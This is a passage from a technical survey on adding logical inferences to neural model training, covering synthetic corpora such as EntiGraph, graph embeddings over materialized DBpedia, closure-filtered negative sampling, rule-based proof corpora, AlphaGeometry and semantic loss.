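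Varied wording accounts for part of the effect. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, augmentation also improved accuracy on rephrased versions of facts in the training text, which require no inference. EntiGraph's advantage over paraphrase is harder to explain this way. In the doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) measured how many short word sequences the new texts shared with the originals. For sequences of four tokens, the overlap was 3.7% for EntiGraph and 3.0% for paraphrase, so both differed about equally from the original wording. However, this overlap doesn't measure how much the new texts differed from one another, and many paraphrases of one article could all be alike.

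A serious concern with EntiGraph was that the gain might come from GPT-4's own knowledge, because GPT-4 wrote the training text and was far stronger than the model being trained. But GPT-4 scored only 51.3% on the questions without the articles, less than the EntiGraph model. Yang also repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, which was about as capable as the model being trained, as the writer. Accuracy was lower at every dataset size but improved at the same rate, and EntiGraph still beat paraphrases by the same writer. GPT-4 may have contributed some knowledge, or just written better text, but its knowledge can't have been the main source of the gain. Deductive closure training avoids this problem because the model learns from its own writing. Lampinen and colleagues avoided most of it by using nonsense words.

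The inferred statements themselves best explain the results on MQUAKE and on reversals, where models trained on the asserted facts alone almost always failed. The evidence from EntiGraph is less direct because its text mixes new connections with restatements, summaries and opinion, and nobody has trained a model on each part separately.

Even when inferred statements help, the network may learn only those statements and not how to infer new ones, as in the experiment by Karmim and colleagues.

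### Sound reasoners and fallible ones

A reasoner is sound if everything it derives follows from its premises. Vadalog can show which facts and rules produced the figure of 6.9, and it will produce the same figure every time. Soundness doesn't guarantee that the premises are true. Rule 1 treats the market as open unless the database records a closure, so if someone forgets to enter one, the reasoner will accept orders that the real market refused. It also can't derive anything that its rules don't cover.

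A language model can draw conclusions from a novel or a news article without formal rules, including likely conclusions that no strict rule would allow. It also makes mistakes. Yang's thesis reports a check of 150 sentences from the EntiGraph text. About 53% were subjective, such as interpretations of a character, and the articles supported 94.4% of the rest, so about 2.6% of all the sentences were unsupported factual claims. If the sample is typical, the full corpus contains roughly 12 million tokens of such claims, about nine times the length of the original articles. Harder material, such as research papers, might lead to more unsupported claims.

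Errors also build up when one inference relies on another. If each step is right 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent, all four steps of a four-step conclusion are right only 81% of the time. Akyürek and colleagues drew only one round of implications from each seed. Their double-check removed enough errors to turn a loss of 4.2 points into a gain of one. But the same model drew and checked the inferences, so a false statement that is consistent with the model's other outputs can pass every check.

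A reasoner and a language model can also divide the work. In the trading example, the reasoner drew the inferences and the language model worded the questions. *Please, Vadalog, tell me why* (Baldazzi, Ceri and colleagues, 2024), a later demonstration, used Llama 2 to explain Vadalog's inferences to users, working from the record of those inferences. The language model can still misstate a conclusion, but a program can compare its text with the reasoner's record. There is no such record for the connections that GPT-4 wrote for EntiGraph, so Yang had to check the sentences by hand.

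## Adding inferred links before computing graph embeddings

An embedding method computes a vector for each entity from the links in a knowledge graph. Researchers can run it on the asserted triples alone, then again after a reasoner has added its conclusions. This isolates the effect of the inferences better than training a language model on inferred sentences does, because the language model also gets new wording and extra practice from those sentences.

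### How RDF2vec works

RDF2vec, a method from 2016, treats paths through a graph as sentences. It has two stages:

1. A program starts at an entity, follows a random link, follows another from there, and so on, writing down each name it passes. Paulheim (2023), in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings meet Symbolic Schemas*, gives the example "Mulholland Dr., director, David Lynch, nationality, US".
2. Word2vec, a method for learning word vectors from text, trains on these walks. It adjusts the vectors so that each name helps to predict the names near it.

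In the version used here, the probability of finding the name c near the name w is

$$p(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(u_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(u_{c'} \cdot v_w)}$$

where v_w is the vector for w, and u_c is a second vector that represents c as a neighbour. In practice, word2vec approximates this by comparing each real neighbour with a few random names. Entities whose walks pass through similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, which an ordinary classifier can then use as input.

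DBpedia, a graph extracted automatically from the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles, has about six million entities. Taking up to 500 walks of up to eight steps from each entity gives RDF2vec more than 20 billion tokens to train on. Because the number of walks is limited, a walk that follows an inferred link replaces one that might have followed an asserted link.

### DBpedia with and without its inferences

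In *More is not Always Better*, Iana and Paulheim (2020) started with 50,000,412 DBpedia triples. DBpedia's ontology had 75 subproperty rules, each stating that one relation implies a more general one, but it did not specify which relations were symmetric, transitive or the inverse of another. To fill this gap, they copied the properties of matching relations in Wikidata. Separately, they used DL-Learner, a program that finds likely rules in data, and removed its bad suggestions for inverse relations by hand.

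They then applied the rules until no new triples followed. The Wikidata rules added 505,838 triples and the DL-Learner rules added 741,230, about 1% and 1.5% of the original graph. More than half of the additions came from transitive relations.

For each of the three graphs, Iana and Paulheim trained four sets of vectors, using walks of four or eight steps and 200 or 500 numbers per vector. They tested the vectors on predictions about cities, universities, companies, films and albums, and on judging how similar or related two entities or documents are.

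| Task | Settings in which the original graph did best |
|---|---|
| Classification | 19 of 20 |
| Regression (predicting a number) | 15 of 20 |
| Similarity of entities | 16 of 20 |
| Relatedness of entities | 13 of 20 |
| Similarity of documents | 0 of 4 |

Some of the losses were large. With four-step walks and the shorter vectors, the best classifier for albums was right 76.4% of the time on the original graph, 70.1% with the Wikidata inferences and 68.8% with the DL-Learner ones. With eight-step walks, the figures were 74.5%, 62.4% and 62.8%. The 20 classification settings come from five datasets with four sets of vectors each, so they are not independent trials, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

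Documents were the exception, because the DL-Learner graph always gave the best combined score for them, though the Wikidata graph fell slightly or clearly below the original in two of the four settings. Iana and Paulheim don't know why documents differ. They suggest that a few more links may not have distorted the walks much, because the entities in those documents already had 2,088 links on average, compared with 18 or 19 for films and albums.

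### How 1% more links changed the walks

The most common relation made up about 3% of relations in the original walks and 14–18% in walks on the enlarged graphs. Three relations about places (location, country and locationCountry) together appeared in about 20% of the four-step walks and 30% of the eight-step ones.

Suppose a record label has links to its founder, its best-known album and its home city. The first step of a random walk from the label leads to a place one time in three. If a reasoner adds links to the region and the country, that step leads to a place three times in five. Most links from a place lead to other places, so a walk that reaches one will probably stay among places, and the added links will affect longer walks more. Like the stored rules in the utility problem of the 1980s, each added link uses resources whether or not it is useful.

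This fits the results for albums, where location probably matters less than for cities. Albums lost the most accuracy even though their average number of links rose by less than 0.01%, compared with about 1% for cities. The loss must have come through their neighbours, such as artists and record labels.

Some of the shift is unexplained. The two enlarged graphs produced almost identical distributions of relations (correlation above 0.99), although their inverse and transitive rules differed a lot. Their subproperty inferences were nearly the same, so these may have caused more of the shift than the transitive ones did. A control graph with half a million random links would have shown whether the content of the inferences mattered or whether any addition of that size would have skewed the walks.

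The inferences were also unreliable. Two people checked samples of 100 added triples and judged 65.5% of the Wikidata additions and 61.5% of the DL-Learner additions to be true. Because most of the triples were correct, Iana and Paulheim conclude that errors do not explain the losses, but a third of half a million triples is still a large number of false statements. Comparing the two enlarged graphs supports their view better, since the DL-Learner graph had more false triples but beat the Wikidata graph in six of the eight overall comparisons of entity similarity and relatedness. However, the experiment tested only borrowed and guessed rules, and a carefully built ontology might do better.

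### When a missing fact is a signal

Iana and Paulheim also argue that adding true inferences can do harm. DBpedia records that Ayda Field's spouse is Robbie Williams, but not that Robbie Williams's spouse is Ayda Field. She is known mainly as his wife, and he is known mainly as a musician, so the missing link reflects what Wikipedia's editors thought worth mentioning. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". About 18,100 spouse links exist in one direction only, compared with 9,800 in both. DBpedia also gives Copernicus as the doctoral advisor of Georg Joachim Rheticus but does not list Rheticus as a student of Copernicus, who is famous for other things.

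Paulheim turned this into a thought experiment. DBpedia mostly leaves out people's gender, but about 80% of the subjects of its spouse links are women. At that rate, 100 marriages between a man and a woman, each recorded once, would have the woman as subject in 80 cases. Guessing that every subject is a woman and every object is a man then gives the correct gender for 160 of the 200 people. A person's position in the link therefore provides 0.28 bits of information about their gender, out of the one bit needed to determine it.

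A reasoner then adds the 100 reverse links. They are all true, but every person is now the subject of one link and the object of another, so position gives no information and guesses are right half the time.

A program can remove the inferred links from the ten-class chain, but it cannot determine which of two opposite spouse links an editor wrote and which the reasoner added. Materializing spouse links therefore loses information unless the reasoner stores the inferred ones under a separate name, such as "inferred spouse".

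The example shows that this kind of loss can happen, but not that it lowered the scores in the experiments. Standard RDF2vec ignores the order of names within a stretch of a walk, so it can pick up the direction of a link only indirectly. The value of the signal also depends on the task. The signal helps predict gender or fame, but the reverse link is more useful for answering "Who is Robbie Williams married to?"

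### Results with other embedding methods

Iana and Paulheim expected methods like TransE to perform worse too, because they also give relevant and irrelevant triples equal weight. Later results are mixed. In *Experiments in Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Christou and Shimizu (2026) added about 21,000 "instance of" triples, and then about 3,400 "subclass of" triples, to a standard test graph with 272,115 training triples. They tested link prediction, which involves ranking candidates for the missing entity in a triple, and measured performance by mean reciprocal rank. They kept the original test triples, which did not include the new relations.

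| Method | Original graph | With types | With types and superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.414 | 0.549 | 0.557 |
| RESCAL | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| TransR | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.306 |
| DistMult | 0.321 | 0.110 | 0.154 |
| ComplEx | 0.306 | 0.084 | 0.130 |

The same class knowledge helped TransE a great deal and badly hurt DistMult and ComplEx. Christou and Shimizu note that DistMult is suited to symmetric relations, which "instance of" and "subclass of" are not. That can't be the whole explanation, because ComplEx can represent one-way relations and its performance dropped just as much. They used the same training settings for all these methods, which may have favoured TransE. The added triples came from Wikidata, so they were new assertions, not inferences. The study shows that extra class knowledge can help a graph embedding, but it doesn't show that materialization helps.

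A schema can also shape an embedding without adding links to the data. Paulheim describes a method that builds a small prototype graph from the schema, learns vectors for it, and uses them as starting points for the real entities' vectors. The method improved clustering and classification but made link prediction slightly worse.

### Using the closure to choose false examples

A reasoner's conclusions can also be useful as a check on the training data. Some ontology embeddings represent each class as a ball, with centre f and radius r. If a is a subclass of b, the ball for a should lie inside the ball for b:

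$$\lVert f(a) - f(b) \rVert + r(a) \le r(b)$$

A method trained only on true statements could satisfy them all by giving every class the same ball, so it needs false examples as well. A program usually makes these by replacing one class in a true statement with a random one. For each false example, training reduces the penalty

$$\max(0,\; r(a) + r(b) - \lVert f(a) - f(b) \rVert + \gamma)$$

which reaches zero when a gap of at least γ separates the balls.

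Some of the "false" examples are true. The program might turn "beagles are dogs" into "beagles are mammals". The penalty would then push the beagle ball out of the mammal ball while the asserted links pull it in. In the ten-class chain, replacing the upper class of an asserted link with one of the eight classes not in the link gives 72 possible "false" examples, 36 of which are true.

*DELE* (Mashkova, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2024) computes much of the deductive closure in advance and discards any candidate false example that appears in it. It also creates false examples for every type of statement in the ontology, whereas earlier methods covered only one type. The paper tests three embedding methods on four tasks. The table gives the average rank of the correct answer on two of these tasks, so lower is better.

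| Task | Method | Original | More types of false example | The same, filtered by the closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein functions | ELEmbeddings | 21,198 | 9,603 | 9,488 |
| Protein functions | ELBE | 4,229 | 12,920 | 12,900 |
| Protein functions | Box²EL | 1,988 | 2,129 | 2,161 |
| Food classes | ELEmbeddings | 4,659 | 5,015 | 5,022 |
| Food classes | ELBE | 6,695 | 5,428 | 5,427 |
| Food classes | Box²EL | 3,900 | 7,550 | 6,865 |

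Most of the change came from adding new types of false example, which helped some methods and hurt others. Filtering improved the average rank in eight of the twelve comparisons across the four tasks, but by more than 3% in only one (Box²EL on food classes). Every model used the same random seed, so the smaller differences could be chance.

Mashkova and colleagues suggest that filtering has little effect because a randomly chosen statement in a large ontology is rarely true. To test this, they used some true statements from the closure as false examples for the food ontology. Reducing the share of these true statements improved performance, most of all when that share was high. Filtering is therefore an easy precaution for most ontologies and important for those with many inferences.

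The closure is also useful in testing. A model asked for a protein's function may first list more general functions that already follow from the training data, and an ordinary test counts these true answers as mistakes. Mashkova and colleagues remove them from the ranking, along with test questions whose answers follow from the training data, so that the score measures the prediction of new facts. For ELEmbeddings, an average of 48 such statements ranked ahead of the correct protein function. That is a small part of the correct function's rank of 21,198, but such statements could affect a high-scoring model more. For Box²EL, removing them raised the share of correct answers in the top ten from 28% to 31%.

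### Schema injection for link prediction

Schema injection uses an ontology's classes and rules to guide link prediction. In *Treat Different Negatives Differently*, Hubert, Monnin and colleagues (2023) put the rules into the training loss, which treats false triples that break a rule differently from those that don't. For example, the relation "spouse" requires a person on each side, so pairing Ayda Field with Copernicus is false but follows the rule, while pairing her with Paris breaks it.

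Choosing only plausible false triples can leave too few to train on. Diliso, Fanizzi and d'Amato (2026), in *PyKEEN-NSX*, found that restricted methods often run out of candidates and fill the gap with random ones. On a graph of Italian cultural heritage, one method ran short of the 40 false examples requested per triple for 99% of the triples. It scored 0.674, almost the same as random selection (0.686). A method that ran short for only 16% of triples scored 0.370. Both methods used patterns in the graph and no ontology, but methods based on class rules can run short in the same way. Researchers who don't check for this may attribute a score to the schema when it came from the random examples.

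An incomplete schema is another obstacle, which Robert, Monnin and Faron address in "Schema Injection in the Wild for Link Prediction" (*Companion Volume of the 22nd International Conference on Semantic Systems*, 2026).

Some graphs include explicit statements that a fact is false. These are more dependable than missing links, since a link may be missing because the fact is false, unimportant or not yet recorded. In *Improving Knowledge Graph Embeddings through Contrastive Learning with Negative Statements* (2025), combining vectors learned from true and explicitly negative Wikidata statements gave the best link prediction for every method tested.

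### What carries over to language models

The crowding effect carries over most directly to language models. Karmim and colleagues' GPT-2 model lost single facts when inferred conclusions made up most of its training mix. People also choose what to write about, so text indicates which facts are important, as DBpedia's one-way links do. If a program adds text that mentions Robbie Williams's marriage to Ayda Field as often as his music, a model might come to treat both as equally important, but none of these studies tested this.

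The losses on DBpedia do not show that inferred sentences are bad for language models. Iana and Paulheim did not test for the inferred facts themselves, but users often ask language models for such facts. Adding inferred statements to the training text did help language models on reversal tests. A sentence can also mark a fact as minor or inferred, which an ordinary triple cannot do.

The lesson from DELE applies to any program that generates wrong options for questions. Peng and Decker's program excluded wrong options that the graph listed as true, but such a check can miss facts that follow from the graph without being listed in it. For example, a model asked what a beagle is could be marked wrong for choosing "mammal" instead of "dog", even though a beagle is both. Running a reasoner first would remove "mammal" from the wrong options without adding any inferred sentences to the training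 text.

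## Teaching rules through generated proofs and logical penalties

When Karmim and colleagues added inferred facts to their training text, the model learned those facts but not how to infer others. Researchers have tried to teach the inference itself in two ways. Some train a network on many small deductions generated by a program, in which the names and facts change but the logic stays the same. Others add a penalty to the training loss whenever the network's outputs break a rule.

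### RuleTaker

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, generated their training data in four steps:

1. A program makes up a small set of facts and rules, such as "Bob is big", "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green".
2. A reasoner applies the rules until nothing new follows, and records how it reached each conclusion. Here it derives that Bob is rough, and from that, that Bob is green.
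3. The program turns some of the conclusions into true-or-false questions. It makes false statements by negating a conclusion or by choosing something that the reasoner could not prove.
4. Templates turn the facts, rules and questions into English.

The network receives facts and rules with each question, and the facts and rules change from one example to the next. Big people might be rough in one example and kind in another, so remembering earlier examples doesn't help.

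The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on about 70,000 of these questions. It answered 97.6% of five-step questions correctly after training on proofs of up to three steps, but only 37.2%, worse than guessing, after training on proofs of up to two. A model trained only on questions that required no inference scored 11.2%, because it had learned to call every statement false unless the input contained it, and the correct answer to most five-step questions was "true".

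Clark and colleagues tested whether the model's answers depended on the proofs by taking questions with the answer "true" and deleting one sentence that the proof needed. A theorem prover would then always change its answer to "false", but the model did so only 81% of the time.

Unfamiliar wording was a bigger problem. When people rewrote the facts and rules in their own words, the best model trained on template sentences scored 66.6% overall and 25.4% on four-step questions. Including rewritten sentences in the training data raised the overall score to 98.8%. In a test with hand-written rules about electrical circuits, the model trained on proofs of up to five steps scored 76.7% on the most complex set, while the one trained on single steps scored 97.5%. Almost all the failures were on a kind of question the generator rarely produced.

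### RuleBERT and uncertain rules

RuleTaker's rules have no exceptions, but most rules that programs find in real data do. *RULEBERT* (Saeed, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2021) handled this by giving each rule a probability. For example, the rule that two people who have a child together are married has a confidence of 0.7. Of 7,015 rules that other researchers had found in DBpedia, only 11% had a confidence above 0.95.

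A reasoner for uncertain rules computes the probability w that a conclusion is true, even when several rules conflict. If p is the network's own probability, the training loss is

$$L = -w \log p - (1 - w)\log(1 - p)$$

The training loss is lowest when the network's probability p equals the reasoner's probability w, so the network learns to copy the reasoner's degree of confidence. One rule, with a confidence of 0.718, was that people are not married to their successors in a post. The network came within 0.1 of the reasoner's probability on 89.6% of test questions about this rule, compared with 36.9% after ordinary true-or-false training.

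Saeed and colleagues generated 3.2 million examples from 161 rules. To test whether the training carried over to new rules, they trained a model on only 20 rules and tested it on ten others. It did at least as well as models trained specifically on the new rules when those rules used familiar relations, such as "child" and "parent", and slightly worse when the relations were new. A model trained on chains of up to five uncertain rules had an F1 score of 97.3 on questions that needed no rule, but 65.6 on those that needed three.

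RuleBERT's gains on tests from other sources disappeared with further training. One such test includes questions such as what Gertrude the sheep fears, given that sheep are afraid of wolves. After two passes through that test's own training data, RuleBERT scored 86.3% and plain RoBERTa 67.6%. After three passes, they scored 82.5% and 82.7%, so training on rules had helped the network learn the task sooner but had not raised its final score.

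### Deduction or surface cues

Clark and colleagues left open whether their models were really reasoning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) investigated this with simple if-then problems in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They first set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer performed one round of inference. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps, which showed that BERT is large enough to solve them. If a trained BERT failed on shorter problems, the failure would therefore come from what it had learned.

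They then generated problems in two ways. In the rules-first method, a program picks facts and rules at random and works out which statements are true. In the answers-first method, it first chooses which statements are true and picks facts and rules to match. Either method can produce every problem in the set, but some problems are more likely under one than the other. The table gives accuracy in percent by the number of steps needed.

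| Training problems | Test problems | No steps | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

A network that had learned to apply rules would do about equally well on both kinds of problem. Training on a mixture of the two did not close the gap. The resulting model scored 95.6% on six-step problems from the mixture, but 55.2% after a small change to the answers-first generator.

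BERT could have used the number of rules in a problem as a cue. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so a statement is more likely to be true if the problem has many rules. In the rules-first data, "true" was the more common answer whenever there were more than 40 rules. Balancing the data could remove this cue, but the researchers argue that countless others exist because they come from logic itself, not from careless data collection.

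High accuracy on new problems from the same generator is therefore weak evidence of deduction. But BERT had to answer immediately and learned only from final answers. A larger model trained on written proofs might learn something more general.

### A corpus designed around logic

In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 on such proofs. The model reads some facts and a hypothesis, then must write out the steps that prove or disprove the hypothesis, or say that the facts are insufficient. The corpus, FLD×2, differs from RuleTaker's in five ways. To test each difference, the researchers also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on versions of the corpus without it. The model averaged 47.9 across the benchmarks before this training and 52.0 after training on the full corpus.

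| Feature | RuleTaker | FLD×2 | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Up to 100 words | About 100,000 words | 51.4 |
| Irrelevant statements | Random | Near misses | 50.6 |
| Deduction rules | 2 | About 50 | 50.7 |
| Length of proofs | 1–5 steps | 1–8 steps | 51.1 |
| Ways to word a formula | A few | Dozens | 51.3 |

The vocabulary is large because examples alone do not show how far a rule extends. A model trained only on deductions about the Earth could learn to apply the rule only to the Earth. Combining words at random produces facts that nobody has stated, so the model can rely only on the form of the argument.

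The near misses teach the model when not to draw a conclusion. If a rule requires both F and G, the program may supply only F. In preliminary tests, models often drew the conclusion anyway.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that every valid deduction in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", can be built from a small set of basic rules. The corpus therefore uses those rules. It also includes common shortcuts such as the syllogism, because language models have trouble with long proofs.

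The ablations only partly support these arguments. On the logic benchmarks, removing the near misses lowered the score by 2.3 points and reducing the number of rules lowered it by 1.8, but neither a small vocabulary nor uniform wording lowered it. All five reduced versions also scored about two points lower on a group of general-knowledge and science tests. If each feature taught something different, these losses should have differed.

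Morishita and colleagues also trained the 70-billion-parameter model on FLD×2 and on three earlier corpora, using 100,000 examples from each. The overall averages cover 31 benchmarks, none of which came from the generators.

| Training corpus | Overall | Logic | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 57.4 | 60.0 | 46.2 |
| PARARULE-Plus | 60.4 | 57.7 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| RuleTaker | 62.7 | 61.4 | 62.1 | 50.8 |
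| FLD | 64.2 | 65.7 | 63.6 | 52.0 |
| FLD×2 | 64.4 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 52.4 |

Accuracy also improved on problems quite different from those in the corpus. It rose from 32.3% to 42.6% on HumanEval, a programming test, and from 84.0% to 95.7% on a test that requires guessing the missing premise behind an observation rather than deducing a conclusion.

These gains are much better evidence of a general skill than high accuracy on a generator's own problems. They can't come from new knowledge of the world, because the facts in the corpus are random, or from extra training alone, because PARARULE-Plus provided just as many examples and hardly helped. Cues such as the number of rules are also unlikely to work on tests that other people wrote.

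It is less clear which part of the training taught that skill. RuleTaker and PARARULE-Plus are alike in all five features, yet RuleTaker raised the overall average by 2.7 points and PARARULE-Plus by 0.4. FLD×2 has a larger vocabulary and more rules than FLD, but the model trained on it scored only 0.2 points higher. Some of the improvement may come from practice at writing careful steps or at saying when the facts are insufficient. A control corpus with the same format but invalid proofs would help separate these explanations. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models with extensive training in reasoning may gain less.

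Training on random facts can displace real ones, so the researchers used an optimizer that keeps the weights close to their original values. Without it, training the smaller model on PARARULE-Plus lowered its average score from 47.9 to 43.5 and its mathematics score from 39.6 to 29.1.

### AlphaGeometry

The best-known system trained on generated proofs is AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. It proves theorems about points, lines and circles at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Few human geometry proofs are written in a form a computer can check, so the team generated its own.

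Many geometry proofs depend on adding something to the diagram. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, one can mark the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner. This gives two triangles with matching sides, and the rest of the proof is routine. The hard part is thinking of the midpoint, because the problem doesn't mention it and there are endless other points to try.

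The team obtained examples of such additions by working backwards:

1. A program draws a random diagram, which may include the midpoint along with many other points.
2. A deduction engine derives everything that follows from the diagram, using geometric rules and algebra.
3. For each conclusion, the program traces back to find the premises and steps that the proof needs.
4. If the proof needs a point that the statement of the theorem doesn't, the program moves that point from the problem into the solution.

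The program starts with the helpful point, while a solver that sees only the finished problem has to search for it. The argument from epiplexity implies that a model should learn more from this kind of data than from a materialized class hierarchy, which a few lines of code can undo.

From nearly a billion random starting diagrams, the program produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, 9 million of which needed a point added to the diagram. The team trained a language model with 151 million parameters on all of them, then fine-tuned it on the 9 million. The engine handles all the deductions when solving a problem. It first derives all it can, and if that isn't enough, the model suggests a point to add and the engine tries again with the larger diagram.

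### What the model added to the engine

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 IMO problems from 2000 to 2022.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Full engine (geometric rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine with points from human-written heuristics | 18 |
| Full AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry, model trained only on the 9 million proofs with added points | 21 |
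| AlphaGeometry, model without fine-tuning | 23 |

The engine solved 14 problems without any neural network, so the model contributed at most 11 of the 25. Compared with the heuristics, it contributed seven.

The model trained only on proofs with added points solved four fewer problems than the full model, even though the 91 million proofs it left out contain only steps that the engine can already infer. The team suggests that predicting the engine's deductions taught the full model which points the engine could use. But the full model also trained for about eleven times as many steps, so some of the difference may come from the longer training.

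Later work has cast doubt on how much the model had to learn. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) solved only four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry using symbolic methods alone. Wu's method turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations, and adding it to AlphaGeometry raised the number of problems solved to 27.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, went further by replacing the neural network with random choice. Their engine ran about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and solved 15 problems on its own. It solved 25 when extra points were added at random, and 28 when the choice followed simple preferences, such as for points where three or more lines meet. They also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs mistakenly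 assumes, without proof, that three points lie on a line, so they credit AlphaGeometry with 24.

On a new set of 409 problems, AlphaGeometry solved 43.3%, random points 49.9% and the simple preferences 64.3%, with a similar number of attempts. The comparison is not entirely fair to AlphaGeometry's model, which ran with the older engine and a much narrower search than in the original study. Duan and colleagues did not test it with their new engine. Even so, the 11 extra problems no longer look like strong evidence of learned geometric insight, because a fast engine can find many of the same proofs by trying enough points.

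*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the first version. AlphaGeometry2 has a better engine, a stronger language model and improved training data, so the gain doesn't show how much the proofs contributed. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Google DeepMind used AlphaGeometry2 for the geometry problem at the 2024 IMO and AlphaProof for the rest. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 IMO. In July 2026, RedNote, a Chinese company, had the first AI model to get a perfect score (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

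### Semantic loss

Researchers can also teach a rule without generating any proofs, by penalizing outputs that break it. Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced a widely used penalty in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2018). Suppose a network assigns probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to several yes-or-no statements, and α is a rule about them. The semantic loss is

$$L(\alpha, p) = -\log \sum_{x \models \alpha} \; \prod_{i:\, x_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\, x_i = 0} (1 - p_i)$$

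Each x is one way of marking the statements true (1) or false (0), and the sum covers every x that obeys the rule. If we treat the statements as independent, the sum is the probability that the rule holds. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

Take the rule that every beagle is a dog, and a photograph to which a network gives a probability of 0.9 for "beagle" and 0.3 for "dog". There are four combinations:

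- **Beagle and dog:** 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27
- **Not a beagle, but a dog:** 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03
- **Neither:** 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07
- **Beagle but not a dog:** 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which breaks the rule

The first three add up to 0.37, so the loss is −ln 0.37, or about 0.99. Training changes the weights to reduce it. If the probability of "dog" rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09.

This calculation doesn't require a label for the photograph, so the rule can provide a training signal where labels are scarce. But the loss also falls, to 0.07, if the network lowers the probability of "beagle" to 0.1 and leaves "dog" at 0.3. The rule is then almost certain to hold, but the network no longer recognizes the beagle. Preventing this requires labels for at least some photographs.

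The calculation can require a lot of computing, since thirty statements have more than a billion combinations of true and false values. Programs can often avoid listing them all by converting the rule into a compact arithmetic formula, but Marra and colleagues caution that for some rules the formula becomes exponentially large.

### Making a language model consistent

Diego Calanzone, Stefano Teso and Antonio Vergari applied semantic loss to language models in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2024). A language model may output that an albatross is a bird and that all birds are animals, but also that an albatross is not an animal. They fine-tuned a model so that its probabilities of such statements being true agreed with a set of facts and rules. The model became more consistent, including on similar facts absent from its fine-tuning data, and it needed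 no external reasoner when answering.

The earlier whale example shows how semantic loss differs from deductive closure training. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "whales are fish", 0.1 to "whales have gills" and 0.9 to "whales are mammals". If fish must have gills and can't be mammals, the rules hold with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.406, and the semantic loss is 0.90. Deductive closure training would train only on the sentences it labels true. Semantic loss adjusts all three probabilities directly. The strongest adjustment is to "whales are fish", because lowering that probability reduces the loss fastest.

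A model can be logically consistent and still be wrong. For example, a model that labels both "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is an animal" as false satisfies the rule that every bird is an animal.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can satisfy a rule by giving the rule's symbols the wrong meanings, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Marra and colleagues give an example in which a network receives three images of handwritten digits at a time and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. If the network labels every image 0, it always satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0, and the semantic loss is zero.

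Suppose the network gives all images of the same digit the same label, and the training data includes every sum from 0 + 0 = 0 up to those that make 9. Write f(k) for the label it gives to the digit k. Because 0 + 0 = 0, f(0) must be 0. Because each later digit is the previous one plus 1, f(k) must be k × f(1). Labels stop at 9, so f(9) = 9 × f(1) can't be more than 9, and f(1) must be 0 or 1. The rule therefore allows only the correct labelling and the one in which every digit is labelled 0.

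The rule therefore excludes almost every mistake, but not the easiest one, which is to label every image 0. In principle, a single labelled image of any other digit would exclude that mistake too. So would giving the network the actual sums, as in the original version of this task, because two images that add up to 7 can't both be 0.

Shortcuts are harder to notice when the final answers are right. Marra and colleagues also describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because it has to stop for both, it could learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still make the right driving decisions in an ordinary car. If engineers used the same network in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights, it might not stop for people.

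### Why a penalty does not guarantee compliance

Training minimizes the total of the ordinary loss and the penalty, so the network can accept some of one to reduce the other. Suppose someone has correctly labelled a photograph as a beagle but mistakenly marked it as not showing a dog. The network is already certain about the beagle and gives "dog" a probability of b. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the total loss is

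$$-\ln(1 - b) - \lambda \ln b$$

which is lowest at b = λ/(1 + λ). With a weight of 1, the network settles on 0.5. With a weight of 9, it settles on 0.9. No finite weight brings it to 1, although the rule has no exceptions.

Engineers could correct that label, but the penalty would still apply only to the inputs used in training. A network that satisfies the rule on every training photograph may still break it on an unusual new one, and by then its weights are fixed.

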